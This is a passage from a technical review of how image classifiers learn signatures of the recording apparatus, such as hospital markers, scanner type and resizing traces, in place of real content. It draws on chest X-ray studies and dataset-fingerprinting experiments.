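# Detecting when a learned feature tracks the measuring apparatus instead of the world

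## What it means for a feature to track the apparatus

A model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays can raise its score by responding to a small metal marker in the corner of the film. Hospitals differ in their markers and in their pneumonia rates, so the marker helps predict the diagnosis even though it has no connection with the patient's lungs.

Machine learning models learn about the world from records, and a record carries traces of whatever produced it. The apparatus is everything that turns the world into a data record: the device and its settings, the software that processes the file, the routines of the site, and the people who write the labels. An apparatus signature is a regularity in the data that reveals which apparatus made a record. Researchers want to know whether a feature, meaning something a model has learned to pick out, follows the world or the signature. *Variable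 generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) provides a case involving neural networks, which are programs with many internal numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples.

### World, apparatus, record, feature

Let W stand for the state of the world, such as the condition of a patient's lungs, and A for the apparatus. The record X depends on both, so we write X = m(W, A), where m is the measuring process. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes medical images in much this way, as imperfect measurements of an anatomy that nobody observes directly.

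The model receives X and computes features from it, z = g(X). A feature can be the output of a single unit in the network or a weighted combination of many units. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. An input's embedding is the full list of numbers the model uses to represent it. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and that others reuse for many tasks, often by building a small classifier on top of the embeddings. Any signature in the embeddings is then available to all of those classifiers.

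Because g takes only X as input, it has no separate access to W and A. A pale area on a chest X-ray may come from fluid in the lung or from the exposure setting, and nothing in the file indicates which.

The boundary between the world (W) and the apparatus (A) depends on the question. A radiologist treats the scanner as apparatus, but an investigator who wants to know whether a photograph came from a camera or an image generator is trying to measure the origin of the file. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that networks that responded more strongly to traces of image compression were also better at spotting generated pictures.

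### Two tests

The first test changes the apparatus and keeps the world fixed. For the same patient w and two machines a and a′, the feature should stay where it is:

g(m(w, a)) = g(m(w, a′))

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the same condition for a model's predictions and call it counterfactual invariance.

The second test changes the world and keeps the apparatus fixed. For two patients w and w′ who differ in the respect that matters, the feature should move:

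g(m(w, a)) ≠ g(m(w′, a))

A world-driven feature passes both tests. An apparatus-driven feature fails the first, because its value changes with the apparatus while the object stays the same. Four simple features of a chest X-ray show the possible combinations:

| Feature | Change A, hold W | Change W, hold A |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1, whatever the film | stays | stays |
| Presence of one hospital's metal marker | moves | stays |
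| Average brightness of the film | moves | moves |
| Amount of fluid in the lungs, correctly measured | stays | moves |

The top row shows why a second test is needed, since a feature that always equals 1 is completely insensitive to the scanner but useless. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) addresses this problem with a separate requirement, sufficiency, which means that a representation must keep all the information the record holds about the target. Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, discusses both requirements and points out that they can conflict, because a method that removes variation due to the equipment may also remove faint but real signals.

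Average brightness responds to both the lungs and the exposure setting. Many learned features are probably mixtures of this sort, so in practice each test measures how strongly a feature responds, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. The intraclass correlation is one way to combine the two results into a single number. It is the share of a measurement's total variance that comes from differences between the objects measured.

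Both tests depend on varying one factor while holding the other fixed. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) give the example of an experimenter who looks for a brain response to ripeness but shows people only a variety of apple in which the red ones tend to be ripe and the green ones do not. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness. The experimenter can separate the two by using a variety that can be both green and ripe.

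Images from two hospitals differ in both the machine and the people scanned, so comparing them cannot show which of the two a feature tracks. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, makes this point about brain scans, where the label "site" covers the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited. Scanning the same people at several sites would separate the effects of the scanner and its settings from differences between the people.

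### How the apparatus becomes linked to the label

Training data pair each record with a label Y, for instance "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Consider a hospital that has a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds and a fixed machine for people who can walk in. In the diagram below an arrow means "affects":

- general health → state of the lungs (W) → label (Y)
- general health → choice of machine (A)
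- state of the lungs (W) → film (X) ← choice of machine (A)

The machine used predicts the label because poor health both brings on pneumonia and sends patients to the portable machine. This is confounding, in which the apparatus and the label are associated in the data although neither causes the other. Zech and colleagues found an example within a single hospital, where the wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia.

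Selection can also link a machine to a disease. If an archive keeps every film from one machine but only the confirmed cases from another, the fact that a film came from the second machine will predict disease in the archive but nowhere else. Both Castro and colleagues and Veitch and colleagues treat selection as distinct from confounding, since it arises when someone gathers the data and not when the machine makes the record.

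The signature can also enter through the label, which adds an arrow from A to Y. The people or programs that write the labels each have their own way of labelling. In the X-ray data, one hospital's labelling program counted a film as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned the disease only as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources applied. Castro and colleagues observe that a model trained on tumour outlines drawn by radiologists learns to reproduce the radiologists' way of drawing them and not the true anatomy. This route is harder to notice than the others because, when the same people or programs also label the test data, a model that copies their way of labelling is scored as accurate.

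Because of confounding, a feature driven by the world can still carry information about the apparatus. Suppose that 40% of the patients at the portable machine and 10% of those at the fixed machine have pneumonia, with equally many films from each machine. A perfect pneumonia feature, equal to 1 when the disease is present and 0 otherwise, passes both tests. Yet when it equals 1, the film came from the portable machine four times out of five. Requiring z to be statistically independent of A is therefore too strict for data like these. For cases in which the label's cause also shapes the record, as disease shapes a film, Veitch and colleagues derive a better condition, which is that an invariant prediction should be independent of the apparatus among records with the same label. Meeting that condition does not prove invariance, and other causal structures call for other conditions, so anyone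 who applies the check has to assume a causal diagram first.

### Why training favours signatures

Ordinary training lowers the number or size of the errors on the training examples and has no term for the reason behind a correct answer. Whenever A predicts Y, using A lowers the error. The same invented hospital shows by how much. If a shadow in the lung is equally telling on both machines, the odds of pneumonia given the film are

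odds = (strength of the evidence in the lungs) × (odds of pneumonia at that machine)

The starting odds are 40 to 60 at the portable machine and 10 to 90 at the fixed one. A shadow that triples the odds brings the probability to 67% on a portable film and 25% on a fixed one. The most accurate model for the pooled data must recognise the machine to adjust for these different starting odds, so a network's doing this is not a sign of faulty training.

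Networks also learn signatures easily. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Both determine which features a network relies on, and it may rely on the more available feature even when another predicts the label better. Signatures tend to be highly available because they are often simple patterns, such as a shift in contrast or a trace of file compression, and are present in every record the apparatus makes. Signs of disease, by contrast, are varied, often faint, and missing from most films. Stojnić and colleagues tested how a signature's link to the label affects learning by making the compression settings of photographs depend on what the photographs showed. The trained networks responded more to compression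 as this link became stronger.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data, but not for the intended reason, and that may fail elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures of the same kind very well, but did no better than chance when the shapes changed places, because it had learned their positions. Tests on pictures of the original kind could not have revealed this, because shape and position predict the same label in them.

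Medical studies therefore distinguish internal testing, on new records from the hospitals that supplied the training data, from external testing, on records from other hospitals. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A signature can raise the internal AUC even if it has no medical content. In the invented hospital, a model that ignores the lungs and gives every portable film a high score and every fixed film a low one ranks 48% of these patient pairs correctly and ties on 44%. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 0.70. Among films from either machine alone, its AUC is 0.5.

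External testing will reveal that this model relies on the machine only if the link between machine and disease is different at the new hospital. Hospitals commonly send their sickest patients to a portable machine, so a model that relies on this link may do well at many of them.

### Encoded, used, harmful

A signature of the apparatus can be encoded, used, or harmful. These findings are easy to confuse, but each needs separate evidence. The signature is encoded if someone can identify the apparatus from the features, used if the model's output depends on it, and harmful if that dependence causes errors.

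Researchers usually test whether an embedding encodes the apparatus with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of a frozen model, whose parameters no longer change. The probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding to predict, say, the hospital. If it predicts well on new records, the embedding encodes the hospital, though the model may not have learned to encode it during training. Rahbar could identify the scanning site from the output of untrained networks, and from the raw scan after shrinking it to a coarse block of 12 × 12 × 12 points.

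A probe can also detect information that a model doesn't use. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, z₁ for the lungs and z₂ for the machine, and a classifier computes 2z₁ + 0z₂. A probe will identify the machine perfectly, but the classifier's output would be the same on any machine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, includes the possibility that a representation holds information, perhaps left over from earlier processing, that later steps never access. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats a successful probe as a sign that a system could use the information, which doesn't show that it does.

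In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the models' sentence representations about as well as from those of models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings the models started with, but probes still recovered some from models trained without them.

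*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) split the decisions of a chest X-ray classifier into a handful of components, including two that tracked the apparatus. One followed the rotation of the film, and a check found that the classifier did not rely on it. The other followed the direction of the beam, front to back or back to front, and did influence the diagnosis.

To establish that a model uses a cue, researchers have to intervene or find a suitable comparison. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) names the main options: manipulate the cue, break its association with the label, or compare the same biological content under different acquisition conditions. The same problem arises with patient characteristics that a model may encode. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues,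 2021) noted that it remained unclear how to establish whether the model used them.

Whether the feature does harm depends on where the model is used. In the invented hospital, adjusting for the machine improves the predictions. In a clinic that X-rays its walk-in patients with a portable machine, the same model would report a 67% chance of pneumonia when the correct figure is 25%. Stojnić and colleagues accordingly tie harm to the stability of the correlation. But Zech and colleagues warn that a model that exploits common medical practice may carry over well to new hospitals and still be of limited clinical use. For example, a doctor who ordered a bedside X-ray already knows that the patient is very ill.

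The beam direction in Huang and colleagues' work seems to be a case of all three. Front-to-back films mostly come from the bedsides of sicker patients, and they also make the heart look larger. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.88 where the beam direction matched the one expected from the diagnosis, and 0.66 where it did not. The two figures come from different patients, so some of the gap may reflect harder cases in the second group.

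## Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Zech and colleagues found the metal markers while comparing three American hospital systems. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), a government research hospital in Maryland; 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York; and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They wanted to test whether a network that detects pneumonia at one hospital works equally well at another. To their knowledge, nobody had checked this for X-ray networks before.

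### Three hospital systems, one diagnosis

They trained three versions of the same network: one on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. Each version then scored films from patients who were absent from the training data, including all the films from Indiana. The AUCs were as follows:

| Training films | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Test: Indiana |
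|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint network scored 0.931 on the pooled films but 0.815 at Indiana. It scored only 0.733 on the NIH films and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films when they were tested separately, so the pooled score overstates its performance at either hospital. A network can score higher on a pool than on either of its parts because the pool adds pairs of patients from different hospitals. Those pairs are easy to rank if one hospital has far more pneumonia, and the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH.

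The pooled score would mislead anyone planning to use the network for screening. Zech and colleagues set the threshold for each test so that the network caught 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, the joint network correctly cleared 71% of pneumonia-free films in the pool, but only 45% at Mount Sinai, 23% at NIH and 23% at Indiana.

The joint network still scored higher at Indiana (0.815) than either single-hospital network, although the films there included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

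### The score from the hospital alone

Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores the film and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its AUC on the pooled test films was 0.861. Calculating the AUC by hand from the counts for the whole collection gives nearly the same figure.

Mount Sinai had 14,515 films with pneumonia and 27,881 without, and NIH had 1,353 with and 110,767 without. Matching every film with pneumonia to every film without it gives 15,868 × 138,648, or about 2.2 billion pairs. There are four kinds:

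| Film with pneumonia | Film without pneumonia | Pairs (millions) | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 1,608 | 73.1% | 1 (correct) |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 405 | 18.4% | ½ (tie) |
| NIH | NIH | 150 | 6.8% | ½ (tie) |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 38 | 1.7% | 0 (wrong) |

AUC = 0.731 + ½ × (0.184 + 0.068) ≈ 0.857

The small difference from 0.861 arises because the published figure covers only the test films.

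The same breakdown helps explain the joint network's AUC of 0.931. About a quarter of the pairs lie within one hospital, where the network's AUC was 0.805 or 0.733, depending on the hospital. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have correctly ranked roughly 98% of the pairs that cross hospitals, as the rule based on the hospital alone also does.

The single-hospital networks could not learn that the two hospitals have different pneumonia rates. By the same arithmetic, the NIH network still ranked roughly 79% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, and the Mount Sinai network 89%. A network can therefore rank many of these pairs correctly without recognising the hospital, perhaps because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. Training on both hospitals raised the share of cross-hospital pairs ranked correctly to 98%, but left ranking accuracy within each hospital about the same.

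### Reading the hospital from the film

A network can use the hospital to make its predictions only if it can identify the hospital from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

The metal marker that distinguishes the left side of the body from the right was an obvious clue to the hospital. To find out whether the network needed it, the researchers divided each film into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region indicated each hospital. Across 100 NIH films, an average of 35.7 regions per film were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The count ranged from 21 to all 49.

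Painting over the marker would therefore probably leave most of the signature in place. Zech and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process or compress their images. However, the regions are not fully independent pieces of evidence, because each is a position in the network's last layers, where it also contains information from other parts of the film.

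The researchers then used a network to distinguish portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 inpatient and 449 emergency test films. They had not thought to control for the differences that explained this result, and found them only afterwards by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose films the archive stored with inverted greyscale, so air looked white. The Fujifilm films also carried distinctive text.

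The department could be identified perfectly from the films, but it would have helped little in finding pneumonia. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, and more than nine in ten of the portable films came from the wards. Counting pairs as before, a ranking by department alone would have an AUC of about 0.51. The researchers did not test whether their pneumonia networks used the department, but given these figures, training probably did little to encourage it.

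### Changing the link between hospital and disease

To test whether a pneumonia network uses the hospital, Zech and colleagues varied how well the hospital predicts the disease. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. In every cohort 5% of the patients had pneumonia, at equal rates in men and women, but the split of the cases between the hospitals changed. They trained a new network on each cohort and tested it on patients from the same two hospitals, mixed in the same way, and on the Indiana films. The table adds the AUC that the hospital alone would give, worked out by counting pairs:

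| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network performed equally well on internal data and on data from Indiana. As the difference between the rates grew, its internal score rose and its score at Indiana fell.

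The internal score rose with the strength of the link between hospital and pneumonia. This dose-response pattern is evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on the hospital in their predictions. Each cohort had the same number of films from each hospital, and the markers, machines and file processing were the same throughout, so a classifier could have identified the hospital about equally well in all five. If the networks had encoded the hospital without relying on it, changing its link with the disease should have made little difference to their scores.

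The two cohorts with most of their cases at NIH help to rule out the possibility that the networks were responding to general signs of illness. Most of the Mount Sinai films showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so a network that responded to such signs would tend to give those films higher scores. That would raise the internal AUC when most pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and lower it when most came from NIH. But the internal AUC rose whichever hospital had most of the cases, as expected if the networks had learned which hospital had more pneumonia in their training data.

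The fall at Indiana is weaker evidence. Indiana had so few cases that the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the cohort with nearly all its cases at Mount Sinai. Less varied training examples could also have contributed to the fall, because nearly all the pneumonia cases in the most extreme cohorts came from one hospital. The internal scores and the gaps between internal and external performance are stronger evidence, since the gap was statistically significant in all four unbalanced cohorts.

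Even so, the experiment cannot show how much of the hospital signal came from the apparatus. The average age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH, so the networks could have recognised a hospital partly by its patients. Zech and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that, without more detail about the patients, they could not tell which factors produced the hospital effect. They add that Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate may partly reflect its looser labelling standard, and that radiologists differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis. Balancing the cohorts equalised the number of positive labels at the two hospitals but did not correct for differences in what the labels meant.

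### COVID-19 radiographs

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups built training sets by taking all their positive films from one collection and all their negative films from another, so any feature that identified the collection also identified the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design to find out what the networks learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

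DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 films, which an online repository had gathered from scientific publications and websites, with the 112,120 NIH films as negatives. The second was meant to be fairer, with both its 1,596 positive and its 96,270 negative films coming from the region of Valencia in Spain, although the negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period. Networks trained on either dataset scored almost perfectly on new films from the same dataset, with AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995. On the other dataset, their AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. The networks lost between 47% and 60% of their advantage over pure guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

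A drop like this can have causes other than reliance on hospital markers, and the researchers checked several. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excess complexity did not explain it. The COVID-19 label might also have meant different things in the two datasets, since films chosen for publication probably show clear signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

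After heat maps highlighted the side markers, they then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film. The network's output for the negative film rose by 13.85 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), which raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. The output for the positive film fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and these swaps changed the output far less. Moving the shoulders of a negative film up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive films, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

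These edits show more directly than the engineered cohorts that the network uses the marker, because the patient's lungs stay the same while the marker changes. However, the published figures for each edit come from only one film or one pair of films, so they show that the network can depend heavily on a marker but not how often it does.

The classifiers had probably learned something about the disease as well. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate image generator to turn negative films into convincing positives, and vice versa. The generator changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the edges of the film. The classifiers usually assigned the altered films to the new class.

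DeGrave and colleagues also warn that part of the performance that survived external testing could come from shortcuts. Networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones, and both datasets contained differences in patient position. They conclude that only a minority of the performance reflects genuine signs of COVID-19. This is an inference, since they measured how much of the performance failed to transfer but not how much of the remainder depended on shortcuts.

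Zech and colleagues describe a comparable risk in detecting a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube, pass tests at many hospitals, and then miss the condition in emergency patients who do not yet have a tube.

How a dataset is assembled affects which signatures it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers to detect particular shortcuts, including differences in sharpness and contrast. If such a detector could separate positive films from negative ones, the dataset contained that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The results for those three collections cover only the properties tested, and a signature may be something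 nobody thought to look for, as with the inverted greyscale at Mount Sinai.

### Signatures in current chest X-ray models

Networks can still easily tell the large public collections apart. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which of four collections a film came from: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, PadChest from Spain, or ChestX-ray14 from the NIH. They used only films taken with the beam passing from back to front, so the network could not use beam direction as a clue. It correctly identified at least 99.9% of the films from three of the collections and 90% of those from CheXpert. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) ran similar tests with several networks, including some tests on images reduced to anatomical structures or contours, and also found bias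 in carefully curated open collections.

Rafferty and Rajan also trained diagnostic networks on each collection and tested them on the others. One network trained on MIMIC-CXR had an average AUC of 0.879 on new films from that collection, but between 0.478 and 0.501 on the other three, which is no better than guessing. The study did not test whether this failure is connected to how easily the sources can be recognised. Wrong labels could also explain it, because two radiologists who reviewed samples from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. Different labelling software cannot explain the drop between those two collections, though, since the same program labelled both.

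The results also varied greatly by network design. Among seven designs trained on CheXpert, the AUC on PadChest ranged from 0.543 to 0.880. Each design was trained only once, so some of the poor external scores may reflect chance differences in training.

Most recent systems start from a foundation model, whose embeddings also carry signatures of the X-ray machine and the institution. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, examined 18 public models using 20,000 chest films from 79 American sites. On average, a linear probe correctly predicted which of 15 manufacturers made the X-ray machine for 85.7% of the films, while always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been right for 31.9%. The probe correctly predicted which of 37 institutions a film came from for 46.6%, compared with 20.3% for always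 guessing the most common institution.

Only three of the 18 models list chest X-ray collections in their documentation, and none lists this one. The signature is therefore readable even in models that probably never could have learned any link between these machines and a disease, as it was in Rahbar's untrained networks.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also compared how different models arrange the same films. For each film, they found the ten others with the closest embeddings, its nearest neighbours, and counted how many of those neighbours two models shared. On average, two models shared fewer than one of the ten. The collection a film came from explained 48% of the variation in agreement between films, while the 14 medical findings explained 10%.

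The models agreed by far the most on a collection of children's X-rays, so part of the collection's effect comes from the patients. No pair of models agreed significantly more or less about films from the same manufacturer than about films from different ones. So although the manufacturer is easy to read from the embeddings, this comparison gives no sign that it determines which films the models place together.

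Neither result shows that a diagnosis depends on the signature. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) applies probes to shortcuts in one model, MedCLIP.

The closest large-scale test of dependence in chest X-ray embeddings examined patient characteristics. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models on ten findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, using 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital. For each of 24 characteristics, they subtracted from the embeddings the part that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then trained a new diagnostic classifier on what remained and measured how much its AUC fell.

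A probe could read the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing that information lowered the diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.018, the largest drop for any characteristic. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in these drops, and the choice of model explained no detectable share. Similarly, the networks in the engineered cohorts relied more on the hospital as it became a better predictor of pneumonia.

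The method removes only what a linear formula can find. A more flexible classifier could still predict sex from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.97. Because heart failure changes how a chest looks, removing information about it may also remove real evidence of disease. A drop in AUC therefore does not prove that the classifier relied on a shortcut. All the films came from one hospital, so the study cannot measure dependence on the site. Kim and colleagues could not repeat the test elsewhere because no other public chest X-ray collection is linked to the necessary patient records.

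## Camera and dataset fingerprints in image models

The test that revealed the source of a chest X-ray was first used on ordinary photographs. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros played a game they called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets used in object recognition research and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance.

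The collections had different aims, and some favoured city scenes while others favoured single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the images of five collections. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing, partly because the cars themselves differed. One collection had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars. Programs trained to recognise cars in one collection also did much worse on the others. Their average precision, a score on which 100 is perfect, fell from 53 on their own collections to 28 elsewhere.

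### Telling web-scale collections apart

Over the next decade researchers built much larger and more varied collections, partly to escape this problem. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three of them. YFCC holds 100 million photographs from Flickr, CC holds 12 million captioned images from across the internet, and DataComp holds a billion captioned images from an archive of web pages. A network trained on a million images from each collection correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples.

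The network did more than memorise its training images. When Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone, networks could memorise which image belonged to which set, but did no better than guessing on new images. The real collections must therefore differ systematically, and the differences are easy to learn. A network with only 7,000 parameters, compared with 27 million in the standard one, still reached 72.4% accuracy. A linear probe on the embeddings of a model that had never been trained on the three collections also identified the collection 76.2% of the time.

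The three collections differ in both subject matter and the apparatus that recorded it, as images from two hospitals do. Flickr users upload landscapes and pictures of their friends, while DataComp has many product photographs on white backgrounds. A network could often tell the collections apart by subject matter alone, so its ability to do so is not yet evidence about the apparatus.

Liu and He tried to rule out low-level signals, the traces that creating or processing a file leaves in its pixel values. They degraded the training and test images in the same way and trained new networks on them. Accuracy was 78.1% with heavy blurring, 75.1% with strong noise, and 78.4% with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They concluded that the networks were using more than low-level signals.

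### How much of the fingerprint is content

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for the source of the fingerprint by removing most of the information from each image and checking whether a new network could still tell which collection it came from. Their baseline accuracy was 82.0% because their training runs were shorter.

| What remained of each image | Accuracy |
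|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high spatial frequencies) | 79.2% |
| A copy rebuilt from a compact code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects, without their names | 73.2% |
| Coarse structure only (low spatial frequencies) | 70.4% |
| A map of what each pixel shows, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
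| The average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

The best evidence that content matters comes from written descriptions of the images. A captioning model described each image in a paragraph, and a text classifier identified the image's dataset from that paragraph twice as often as it would have by guessing. The classifier had no access to the pixels, so it could not detect traces of compression or resizing.

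A row that isolates the low-level signal is harder to find, because fine detail includes the texture of grass and the edges of printed letters as well as traces of file compression. Average colour is also ambiguous. YFCC images are darker than the others, which could reflect how cameras expose a scene or how rarely Flickr photographs have a white background.

The rows also can't be added up to find each kind of information's share. The paragraph adds 33 percentage points over guessing and the fine detail adds 46, but the complete image adds only 49, so the paragraph and the fine detail must contain much of the same information about the collection.

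Zeng and colleagues suggest that low-level signals matter less than content, because accuracy fell only 4.6 points on copies of the images rebuilt by a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder compresses each image into a compact code and reconstructs it from that code, which should blur out many small traces. But some traces may well survive. For instance, an image enlarged from a thumbnail would probably still look soft in the copy.

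Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that traces of this kind explain most of the accuracy. The collections differ in original image size, but networks usually receive every image at 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking a large photograph and enlarging a small one leave different patterns in the pixels.

To test whether networks use the trace left by an image's original size, three trained networks were given 1,000 artificial textures with no subject matter. When the textures started at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures started at 640 × 640, a size common in CC, CC became the most frequent answer, with between 493 and 571. Since the textures had no subject matter, the change in the answers must have come from the size. This is direct evidence that the networks use the trace,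 though real photographs also contain other cues.

Their other experiments are less clear. Shrinking every image to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarging it again lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%, but this destroys real detail as well as weakening the traces of the original resizing. Liu and He shrank their images further and lost only six points, perhaps because they had a hundred times as many training images. Saleknia and Sabokrou also shrank each image, enlarged it to its original size, and trained networks on the difference between the result and the original. These networks reached 88% to 89% accuracy, more than networks trained on the images themselves. However, the difference still includes image content, because it contains the fine detail that shrinking removed, including the edges of objects.

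To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three groups by the similarity of their embeddings from DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. The sorting did not use information about which collection each image came from. The groups matched the collections for 47% of the images, which they take as a sign that the difference in content is small. But this method can miss information that the embeddings contain. When they enlarged DataComp images with a program that sharpens detail and tried to separate them from the originals, sorting into two groups did no better than guessing (50.0%), although a linear probe on the same embeddings was right 76.6% of the time. The sorting may have missed differences in content in the same way, and the 66.1% that Zeng and colleagues obtained from written descriptions suggests that it did.

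So both kinds of information contribute, and nobody has established how much of the 84.7% comes from each. A classifier trained only to name the collection will use any information that helps, and we can infer little from its accuracy about which information it used.

Traces of processing can also distort comparisons between methods on tasks other than source identification. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) examines networks that estimate how far a photograph has been rotated. JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, compresses an image in a grid of small square blocks, which tilts when the image is rotated. Tests with noise textures, which have no upright direction, showed that some networks were estimating the angle from this grid. With 1,474 training images, the grid made some estimates more precise but did not determine which method was best. With 83,000, the networks used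 the grid for the fine part of the angle, which partly explained why one family of methods outperformed another.

### Traces of the camera and its settings

To test whether general-purpose models encode information about the apparatus, researchers need to vary it separately from the subject. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) did this for 47 encoders, the networks that turn an image into an embedding. Twenty-four were of the same type as CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. Another 11 were supervised, meaning they learned from images with category labels. The other 12 were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels, for example by giving similar embeddings to two altered copies of one image.

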